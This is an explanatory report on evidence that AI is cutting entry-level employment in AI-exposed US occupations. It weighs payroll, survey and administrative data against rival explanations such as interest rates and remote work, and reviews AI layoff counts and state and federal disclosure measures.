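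Between 1980 and 2018, the average pay of bookkeeping clerks rose 39 percent while their number fell 31 percent. The rise in pay combines a change in what the work paid with a change in who did it. If the kind of clerk who disappeared had earned half the average, the change in who did the job would have raised average pay by about 23 percent by itself. If they had earned 80 percent of the average, it would have raised it by about 9 percent. Comparing the occupation's average pay in the two years cannot show which estimate is closer, because few of the 1980 clerks were still working in 2018.

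Raises for people who stay in their jobs are a better test of whether AI is making experience more valuable. If it were doing so across exposed occupations, experienced workers who kept their jobs there should be getting larger raises than similar workers elsewhere. In the ADP data, their base pay has grown slightly more slowly. The faster growth in starting pay for older hires fits the theory better, and some of the reward for experience may come as bonuses and shares, which these data leave out. So far, the evidence that AI is replacing beginners is stronger than the evidence that it is raising experienced workers' pay.

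### The effect on the national median

In an exposed occupation, losing junior jobs nearly always raises average pay, because juniors earn less than their colleagues. The effect on the national median depends instead on whether the missing juniors would have earned more or less than the country's middle full-time worker, who earns $1,232 a week. Two cases with invented pay figures show how the results can differ:

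| Missing worker | Pay | Experienced colleagues' pay | Average pay in the occupation | National median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service trainee | $750 | $1,000 | Rises | Rises |
| Junior software developer | $1,500 | $2,500 | Rises | Falls |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing the Pew Research Center, note that AI-exposed occupations pay more than average. Their lists of the largest occupations show that pay varies widely within the exposed group. The most exposed fifth includes chief executives, accountants and software developers, but also customer service representatives, receptionists, bank tellers and general office clerks. The least exposed fifth consists mainly of manual and service jobs, such as laborers, housekeepers and dishwashers. An occupation's average pay is also a poor guide to what beginners earn. Many young people in well-paid occupations probably start below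 the national median, so the missing jobs are likely to include some that pay above the median and some that pay below it.

An upper estimate of the effect is still small. If the dashboard's shares applied to the whole country, people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths would have held about 4.2 percent of all jobs in November 2022. The difference between 10 percent growth and an 11 percent fall would then amount to about 0.9 percent of the workforce, or roughly 1.1 million full-time jobs. This is probably too high, because ADP's sample has too many exposed workers and the national survey shows a much smaller gap. The effect on the median, using the earlier conversion of 1.6 percent for each percentage point of the pay distribution, would be:

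| Where the missing jobs would have paid | Change in the national median by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All below the median | About +0.7% |
| 60% below, 40% above | About +0.1% |
| All above the median | About −0.7% |

Even the largest of these changes is only about 0.2 percent a year, far less than the usual swings in the published median.

The table assumes that the missing workers have no full-time job. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations offset about two-thirds of young people's losses in exposed ones, so many of the missing workers may have found other work. If a would-be customer service trainee takes a $700 warehouse job, the median doesn't change, because both jobs pay less than the median. If a would-be developer takes the same job, the median falls, because one worker moves from above it to below it. The more often young people settle for lower-paid work, the less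 likely it is that AI's effect on hiring has raised the national median.

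## Separating AI from other causes

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other occupations. To find out how much of that gap AI caused, researchers would need to know how many young people the exposed occupations would have employed without AI. They can't observe that, so they estimate it using a comparison group, which they choose in one of two ways.

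### Two research designs

An exposure design, such as the Stanford payroll study, compares occupations or industries with high and low AI exposure. In the simplest version:

estimated effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

Comparing exposed occupations with others gives a correct estimate of AI's effect only if both groups would have changed equally without AI, and if AI has not affected the comparison group. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. They employ more graduates, more of their work can be done from home, and some hired unusually heavily during the pandemic. Any of these differences could produce a gap between the groups. One warning sign is a pre-trend, where the groups' paths already differed before the supposed cause began.

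The exposure scores cause problems too. A Brookings review of the research notes that they do not entirely agree, and that several clerical occupations score high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it. Most scores also stay fixed while jobs change. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) scored over 9 million US job advertisements individually. It attributes 52 percent of the decline in average exposure since the third quarter of 2023 to firms advertising a different mix of jobs, and 39 percent to firms changing the tasks within similar jobs. A study with fixed scores would miss the 39 percent.

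An adopter design compares firms or workers that use AI with those that do not. It measures actual use, but the two groups differ from the start. If a company that already plans to shrink its call center buys a chatbot to handle the remaining calls, it will cut more staff than its rivals, but it would have made many of those cuts anyway, so the comparison overstates the jobs lost to AI. If a fast-growing company buys the same chatbot to keep up with demand, the comparison understates them. Firms may also stop hiring because they expect to use AI later, and a study would then count them as non-adopters.

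### A relative gap and a total loss

Neither design can measure the economy-wide loss by itself. Suppose that without AI, exposed occupations and other occupations would each employ 1,000 young people.

| What happens | Exposed occupations | Other occupations | Gap | Total jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people miss out on exposed jobs and find no other work | 800 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 111 people miss out on exposed jobs and all find work elsewhere | 889 | 1,111 | 20% | 0 |
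| 280 people miss out on exposed jobs, and their lower spending costs 100 jobs elsewhere | 720 | 900 | 20% | 380 |

An exposure study would find the same 20 percent gap in all three cases, although the number of jobs lost ranges from none to 380.

A study that compares firms that use AI with firms that don't can even get the direction of AI's effect on employment wrong. If the adopters take customers from their rivals, they might keep 1,000 employees while the rivals shrink from 1,000 to 800. Employment at the adopters would then be 25 percent higher than at the rivals, which could look like a gain from AI even though 200 jobs had been lost.

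The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that empirical studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment. It attributes this to the short time span and firms' still modest use of AI. More years of data would help with both, but researchers would still have to work out how AI had affected the comparison group.

### Checks on the Stanford gap

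Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by holding other traits of occupations constant. The table shows how much less young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

| Trait held constant | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
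| Scope for remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not distinguishable from zero |

Holding education constant makes by far the largest difference, cutting the estimate in half. If the job market for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is the better guide. But if AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, holding education constant removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is better.

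The data cannot settle whether AI exposure or education explains the difference in young people's employment, partly because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. Some evidence suggests that education is not the full explanation. Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed.

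The study also has a clear pre-trend. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, early in the pandemic, and have since lost about 30. By November 2022 they had lost the 13 points they gained, and the further 17-point loss took them below their 2018–2019 level relative to the least exposed. A return to normal can therefore explain the fall before ChatGPT's release, but not why it continued for more than three years afterward. Other lasting changes, including remote work, may have contributed to the later fall.

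A third check is whether the gap appears in national data. For 2022 to 2024, the gap was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey and 13.2 points in the ADP payroll data. The survey's margin of error runs from a gap of 5.5 points to a lead of 1.1 points for exposed occupations, so it includes zero but not the ADP figure. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, to match the ADP sample, hardly changes the result. Without the Census Bureau's population weights, the survey gap rises to 4.7 points.

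Brynjolfsson and colleagues are particularly concerned that young people may have moved to firms outside their sample, such as start-ups. The payroll data would then show a loss of jobs where some workers had only changed employers, like the second row of the example above.

### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame rising interest rates rather than AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. About 38 percent of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive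 to borrowing costs.

They also doubt that companies could have reorganized so quickly. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline that the first Stanford study reported had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI launched its business version of ChatGPT that August. Job advertisements for junior and senior staff fell roughly in parallel. Even so, a general hiring freeze would shrink the youngest group most. In their example, a year without hiring or layoffs cuts the number of workers aged 22 to 25 by 25 percent.

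Unemployment claims show a similar pattern. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of claiming benefits in 22 broad occupation groups. Workers in AI-exposed groups normally have a much lower risk than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, and their risk leveled off after ChatGPT's release. When the analysis allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, the period after the release no longer had a significant effect.

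That regression is weaker evidence than it looks because the interest rate is a single national series that rose while AI use was spreading, which leaves little basis for separating their effects. Unemployment claims also leave out most people who have never been hired, and the Stanford study found less hiring, not more separations. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined millions of LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the shortfall for the classes of 2021 and 2022 began before ChatGPT. These graduates also had trouble getting well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a wider problem than AI.

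In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects effects on goods-producing industries. They acknowledge that it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. A better argument against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates stabilized and then fell.

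They also concede part of the argument about timing. When they controlled for each firm's overall employment changes, the decline among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024. That is a more plausible date for an AI effect than late 2022, and it implies that other causes contributed to the earlier fall.

In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used US administrative records that link employers to their workers. These records do not include occupations, so Tucker compared industries within states. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. Interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. The study supports the Stanford result because it finds the gap in data that do not depend on which firms use ADP.

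Tucker's results are less helpful for identifying the cause. Hiring fell immediately after the release, even though companies need time to adopt new technology, and some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment was lower. A firm that goes from 30 hires among 100 workers to 24 among 80 has a hiring rate of 30 percent both times.

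Sweden offers another test because its central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers writing in ProMarket used that gap to separate the effects of the two and found little evidence that ChatGPT affected job advertisements.

### Remote work

Working from home could also reduce demand for beginners, because they are harder to supervise and learn more slowly away from colleagues. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Occupations that score high for AI exposure also tend to score high for remote work, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings).

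Researchers estimated how far the junior share of new hires fell after 2022 for each standard-deviation increase in exposure, first using each of the two exposure measures separately and then using both together.

| Measure | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.34 percentage points | −0.41 points |
| Remote-work exposure | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |

The joint estimates depend on occupations where AI exposure and the ability to work from home differ. Bank tellers and receptionists have high AI exposure but cannot easily work from home, while many therapists and lawyers can work from home but have relatively low AI exposure. Lambert and Schindler conclude that remote work predicts the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. They also find that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–2022 later shifted towards experienced staff. But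 they do not rule out large effects of AI, and their results concern only the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025.

The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics estimates that remote work can explain 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm from AI exposure.

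Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different result from Lambert and Schindler, even with the same remote-work measure. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll data and defined "junior" by age, while Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and defined it by the seniority of the role. In occupations that cannot be done from home, young people's employment still grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, so remote work is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

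The effects of remote work and AI may also be connected. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, notes that the junior share of hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared. But as his title suggests, he thinks remote work prepared the way for AI. If he is right, some of the later decline needed both causes, and no regression could assign it to just one.

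### Workers and firms that use AI

The most detailed study of AI adopters comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to monthly government records through December 2024. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. Anyone who compared only their 2024 earnings would have mistaken this difference for a benefit of AI.

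After allowing for it, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on hours or earnings, and could rule out an average earnings effect larger than 2 percent. Early-career jobs in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but firms that adopted AI did not drive the decline.

This is good evidence that using a chatbot had little effect on a typical worker's pay in the first two years, but weaker evidence about demand for an occupation as a whole. If clients start using AI instead of paying copywriters, copywriters who use chatbots and those who don't could lose the same amount of work, and the comparison would show no effect. The records also end in 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI.

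Some American evidence points the other way. Frank and colleagues discuss a study that counted firms as AI adopters if they advertised for generative-AI specialists. From 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, although junior employment overall had begun to lag behind senior employment in mid-2022. The Stanford data do not identify firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states where they use it least. However, states also differ in their industries, which could explain some of this pattern.

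The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) uses both designs. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But total employment at firms that report intensive AI use does not differ significantly from that at other firms. These results are compatible, because a firm could hire fewer young people and keep more of its older staff.

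Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Employment need not have fallen by that much, because fewer contracts were ending too. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office occupations and argues that jobs suited to remote work are easier to automate. Lambert and Schindler start from the same overlap between remote work and automation but reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

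### What broad stability can rule out

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for signs of disruption across the US labor market by tracking how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise. The mix was changing slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. A later report, quoted in Fortune (2026), again found stability across the economy.

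The researchers say that their method might miss a small fire on the stove but would show "if the house was burning down." The upper estimate is that young people's missing jobs in exposed occupations equal about 0.9 percent of the workforce. Even if all those young people had moved to less exposed occupations, the occupational mix would have shifted by less than one percentage point in over three and a half years. The test would also miss firms replacing junior staff with senior staff in the same occupation, and job losses that reduced every occupation by the same percentage. It is therefore strong evidence against mass displacement from exposed occupations during the period it covers, but it provides little evidence about beginners.

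Evidence from jobs less exposed to AI also suggests that AI is not the only cause. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. In the United States, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the weakness in the youth job market, because unemployment has risen among both graduates and young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

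A general slowdown could produce that pattern, but AI could still have added to the losses in exposed jobs. And if graduates who cannot find office work take jobs in shops and warehouses, some of the harm will fall on the less exposed workers who would otherwise have had those jobs.

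## Choosing indicators that would reveal harm from AI

Employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen. Researchers may need years to establish how much of the fall AI caused, but the fall shows up much sooner. It makes sense to check first whether any group of workers is doing worse, and then look for the cause.

### Five situations and six indicators

The table shows how six indicators would change in five situations, relative to what would have happened otherwise. Same-person wage growth is the Atlanta Fed's measure of the typical raise. The imputed median is calculated as if everyone without a job fell below it. Displaced workers' earnings include zeros for people who find no work, and are compared with the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs.

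| Situation | Headline median | Same-person wage growth | Imputed median | Affected group's employment-to-population ratio | Entrants' job-finding | Displaced workers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-paid workers lose their jobs and find no others | Up | Little change | Little change | Down | Little change | Down |
| Employers stop hiring beginners | Up if beginners earn less than the median, down if they earn more | Little change | No change or down | Down among the young | Down | No change |
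| Employers lay off experienced workers, who find new jobs at lower pay | No change or down | Little change | No change or down | Brief dip | Little change | Down |
| People keep their jobs but pay stagnates | Slower growth | Slower growth | Slower growth | No change | No change | No change |
| Broad gains | Up | Up | Up | Steady or up | Steady or up | Smaller losses |

The imputed median hardly moves when low-paid workers lose their jobs, because they were already below the median and they stay there. When the headline median rises and the imputed median doesn't, the gap between them is the warning sign.

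Median pay and the unemployment rate together cannot distinguish the loss of low-paid workers from broad gains. If the published median grows 3 percent in a year, everyone may have had a 3 percent raise. Or raises may have been only 1 percent, while 3 million of the country's roughly 120 million full-time workers, all paid less than the median, lost their jobs. By the earlier conversion of 1.6 percent for each percentage point of the pay distribution, those departures would add the other 2 percentage points. If the 3 million then stopped looking for work, November's unemployment rate would have been 4.1 percent instead of 4.0. The employment-to-population ratio would have shown the loss clearly, at 58.2 percent instead of 59.3.

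If employers stop hiring low-paid beginners, the median wage can rise without anyone getting a raise, which can look like broad gains. The headline figures also can't distinguish stagnating pay from many experienced workers taking worse jobs, because unemployment stays low and the median is weak in both cases. Two kinds of harm can even offset each other. If smaller raises reduce median wage growth by 2 points while departures of low-paid workers add 2 points, the growth rate doesn't change.

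### An order of reading

Because a rising median fits both harm and gains, it is a poor place to start. A more reliable order is:

1. Look at employment-to-population ratios by age and education. They include people who have stopped looking for work or never started. For people under 25, treat full-time students separately. If a ratio has fallen by more than its margin of error, go to step 2. If every ratio is steady, go to step 3.
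2. Find out how the group lost work. If fewer entrants are finding jobs and layoffs haven't risen, employers have probably cut hiring. If layoffs have risen, step 4 will show what they cost. If neither has changed, people may simply have retired or stayed in education.
3. Compare same-person raises with inflation, separately for low and high earners if the sample allows. If raises trail prices for a year or more, people are losing ground even though they have kept their jobs.
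4. Check displaced workers' earnings, even if employment and raises look healthy. Someone who moves from an $80,000 job to a $50,000 one still counts as employed, and a few such cases hardly affect the typical raise.
5. Compare growth in the headline median with same-person wage growth. The headline figure normally grows more slowly. If it catches up or pulls ahead for several quarters, low-paid workers have probably left or beginners are missing.
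6. Only then ask whether AI is responsible, by comparing exposed occupations with others and checking whether the gap opened before employers were using AI.

In the spring of 2020 the first step would have been enough. A slow change in hiring could take all six.

A lasting fall in a group's employment-to-population ratio, combined with more layoffs or fewer entrants finding work, would be good evidence of harm, whatever happened to the median wage. The evidence that AI was the cause would be strong if the fall were larger in occupations more exposed to AI, had not begun before AI came into use, and remained after adjusting for education and remote work, and if other occupations had not taken in the people affected. Harm without a fall in employment would show up as raises that stay below inflation, or as displaced workers losing more earnings than people who lost jobs at similar unemployment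 rates in the past.

A claim of broad gains requires more evidence because it covers everyone. Employment ratios would have to be steady or rising overall and among the young and the less educated, and raises would have to exceed inflation for low earners too. Entrants would have to find work at least as easily as before, and displaced workers' losses would have to not be growing. Pay gains for most workers would not meet this standard if one age group were being shut out of work.

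### Timing and precision

The indicators that come out soonest are not always precise enough for the groups that matter.

| Indicator | When it appears | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Employment-to-population ratio | Monthly, about three weeks after the survey week | About 60,000 households |
| Same-person wage growth | Monthly, as a three-month average | About 2,000 people a month |
| Headline median | Quarterly, soon after the quarter ends | A quarter of the household survey's sample each month |
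| Entrants' job-finding | When researchers calculate it; the Dallas Fed's analysis took about four months | About 100,000 people, few of them entrants |
| Imputed median | When researchers calculate it, often years later | Depends on the survey |
| Displaced workers' earnings, survey | Every two years | Roughly 1,000 long-serving displaced workers |
| Displaced workers' earnings, linked records | Usually years later | Thousands to millions of workers |

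For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p have jobs, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a sample of 2,000 people with an employment rate of 60 percent, the margin of error is about ±2 percentage points. The margin for a change between two separate samples of that size is about 1.4 times as large (the square root of 2), or ±3 points, because chance affects both samples. A fall in the true rate from 60 to 59 percent would therefore be too small to distinguish from noise.

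Reducing the margin of error for a change between samples to 1 percentage point would require about 18,400 people in each sample. Even then, a true fall of 1 point would show up as statistically significant only about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 38,000 people in each sample.

Real surveys are usually less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. People in the same household or neighborhood tend to have similar circumstances, so interviewing a second one adds less information than interviewing someone elsewhere. Weights that correct for nonresponse also add noise. If these two effects raised the variance by half, the margins in the example would grow to about ±2.6 points for the level and ±3.7 for the change. The household survey recovers some precision on changes by returning to the same addresses. Three-quarters of its sample is the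 same from one month to the next, and half is the same a year later.

Brookings notes that the household survey is too small for much analysis of narrow age groups by level of AI exposure. As a rough calculation, if the Dallas Fed study's panel of 100,000 people included about 5,000 employed people aged 20 to 24, only about 800 of them would have been in the most exposed occupations. A change in those occupations' share of young workers between two single months would then have a margin of error of about ±1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.9-point fall that Atkinson and Yamco reported. They used 12-month averages, which reduce the noise, but by less than 12 separate samples would because many of the same people appear in several months.

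If the Atlanta Fed's tracker had the same makeup, its monthly sample of 2,000 would include even fewer people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed jobs, about 30. That is too few to show the group's typical raise, although the full sample can show the typical raise for the country.

### Stanford's monthly indicators

Payroll data can supply the numbers that surveys lack. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work, launched three sets of regularly updated figures. One, the *Canaries Dashboard*, tracks monthly employment by age and AI exposure at firms that use ADP. At launch, its sample covered 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022, in more than 730 occupations.

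The first release, described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), showed the same pattern as the payroll study. Since ChatGPT launched, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had shrunk by 3.8 percent a year among people aged 22 to 25 but grown by 1.1 percent a year among workers of all ages.

The dashboard also shows why a fall in employment in exposed occupations needs a comparison group before it is treated as a sign of displacement. Over the latest year, young women's employment fell 5.4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 3.6 percent in the least exposed fifth, a gap of 1.8 points. Much of the fall among young women therefore seems to have a cause that is not specific to exposed jobs. Young men's employment fell less in the most exposed fifth, by 3.1 percent, but it grew 1.1 percent in the least exposed fifth, so the gap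 was larger, at 4.2 points.

The dashboard covers millions of workers, so its sampling error is tiny. But it includes only firms with five years of ADP records, so its sample is unrepresentative in the same ways as the payroll study's. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to expand and reweight the sample. The five-year window also moves forward each month, so the set of firms changes slightly between releases. For tracking a trend, the series in the latest release is therefore better than figures combined from older releases.

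The underlying estimates are not fully settled either. After improving how they process the data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar raw patterns, but estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method. The dashboard is most useful at step 6 of the reading order, because it compares exposed occupations with others every month. Researchers still need household or tax data to check whether the missing workers have found jobs elsewhere. The dashboard also cannot replace the indicators in steps 1 and 2, because it counts employees rather than hires or layoffs and has no population figure to divide those counts by.

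The other two sets of figures are less useful for detecting harm. The Adoption Monitor collects surveys on how many people and firms use AI. The Transformation Tracker follows 12 signs of explosive AI-driven growth. As of May 2026, the lab found strong evidence for two, mild evidence for three and none for seven. One of the two with strong evidence is capital's share of national income, which has been rising for decades. A higher share for capital means a lower one for workers, but it doesn't show which workers lost out, and a trend that long can't be mainly due to AI.

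### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most quoted count of AI job losses comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The firm tallies employers' announcements of job cuts and publishes the count within days of the end of each month. According to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Those cuts were 21 percent of all announced cuts, up from about 5 percent.

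AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because cuts for other reasons fell. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that total announced cuts dropped 41 percent, from 1,170,821 to 692,510. Cuts not attributed to AI roughly halved, from about 1.12 million to 550,000. If the number of AI-attributed cuts had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would still have nearly doubled, to 9 percent. The number of AI-attributed cuts, which did rise steeply, is therefore a better guide than the percentage.

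The monthly count is also erratic. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, puts November's AI-attributed cuts at 20,992, more than 16 times October's. AI use at American companies cannot have changed that much in a month. A few large announcements can produce such a jump, and some cover multiyear plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

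Employers can overstate AI's role in layoffs. Brookings points out that a chief executive who over-hired after the pandemic would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit the mistake. Investors keep asking companies how AI will save them money, which gives executives another reason to do this. Announced cuts may also never take place, or may happen through retirements.

Challenger's count also leaves out hiring freezes, unannounced layoffs, freelancers who lose clients, and layoffs in which AI played a part that the employer didn't mention. In Atkinson and Yamco's upper estimate, about 140,000 young people were without work because fewer young people had entered exposed jobs. The count would include none of them, since they had no jobs to lose. Coverage is thin even for ordinary layoffs. The Displaced Workers Supplement recorded 7.4 million displaced people over three years, or about 2.5 million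 a year, while cuts announced in 2026 for any reason are running at about 750,000 a year. Because the count can be too high for some firms and too low for others, it is not a reliable upper or lower limit.

State layoff notices may not show when AI contributes to layoffs, even though Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) acts require employers to warn workers and the state before large ones. In March 2025, New York added a checkbox to its form for employers to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year and none cited AI, according to the National Law Review, which concludes that either AI wasn't contributing to mass layoffs in the state or companies weren't reporting it.

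Some underreporting seems likely. If 5 percent of the companies had cited AI, matching its share of announced cuts in 2025, about eight would have ticked the box. The comparison is loose because a few big employers can account for much of the national count. A company gains nothing by telling a labor department that AI has replaced its staff, though it may gain from telling investors that AI is making it more efficient. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

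The notices also have a size threshold. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, explain that a mass layoff must involve at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the site's staff, or at least 250 full-time employees, within 30 days. A company could dismiss 150 of the 600 people at an office without meeting either test. It could also cut jobs without filing a notice by not replacing people who leave.

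### Tax and unemployment-insurance records

Administrative records avoid the problem of motive because employers report only whom they paid and how much. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which comes from tax data, covers almost all US employment. Records that link workers to employers can also show whether someone who lost a job moved to another or went quarters without pay.

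State earnings records could reveal a hiring freeze even if nobody has been laid off. Suppose 1,000 people graduate from a state's colleges, and 800 of them have earnings in the state a year later. If only 740 of the next 1,000 do, the records show 60 fewer graduates working. To tell whether those 60 are studying, living in another state or unable to find work, researchers would have to link the earnings records to college enrollment and to other states' records.

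The most important missing information is occupation, which Tucker's linked records lacked. Industry is a crude substitute because banking, for example, employs both tellers and software developers. Claims for unemployment benefits record the lost job and are available quickly, but they miss many laid-off workers and most people who have never worked. If employers' quarterly wage reports included each worker's occupation, researchers could follow hiring, pay and job loss in AI-exposed occupations for nearly everyone on a payroll. They would still have to wait months for the data and would need a comparison group to identify AI's effect.

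### Proposals for better data

Most current proposals involve asking employers directly about AI. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs, retraining and hiring tied to AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the data quarterly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025). Three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

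States have moved faster:

| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Checkbox on layoff notices | In use since March 2025 |
| New York | AI Labor Information Act: annual reports on AI's effect on hiring and business practices from businesses with more than 50 employees | Passed both houses in June 2026; awaiting the governor's decision on September 4 |
| Connecticut | Disclosure in layoff notices of whether cuts are connected to AI or other technological change | In effect since October 2026 |
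| California | Notice when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination; quarterly statewide summaries; a study of AI's effect on hiring | Signed September 30, 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |

The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) describes the New York act, and *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that lawmakers urged the governor in September to act on it. A separate New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would write AI disclosure in layoff notices into statute.

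California's law will produce regular public totals, which New York's checkbox does not require. But the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that the law leaves existing penalties and thresholds unchanged, so smaller layoffs will stay out of the count. The New York act looks more promising because it covers hiring, where most of the evidence of harm has appeared so far, but its annual reports would be slow and would leave out small businesses.

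All these measures depend on employers identifying what AI caused. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, which reviews six federal bills, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Counting the hires that AI prevented is even harder, because a company knows how many people it dismissed but would have to guess how many it would have hired without AI. It could report its actual hires by age and occupation without guessing, and researchers could compare them across companies and over time.
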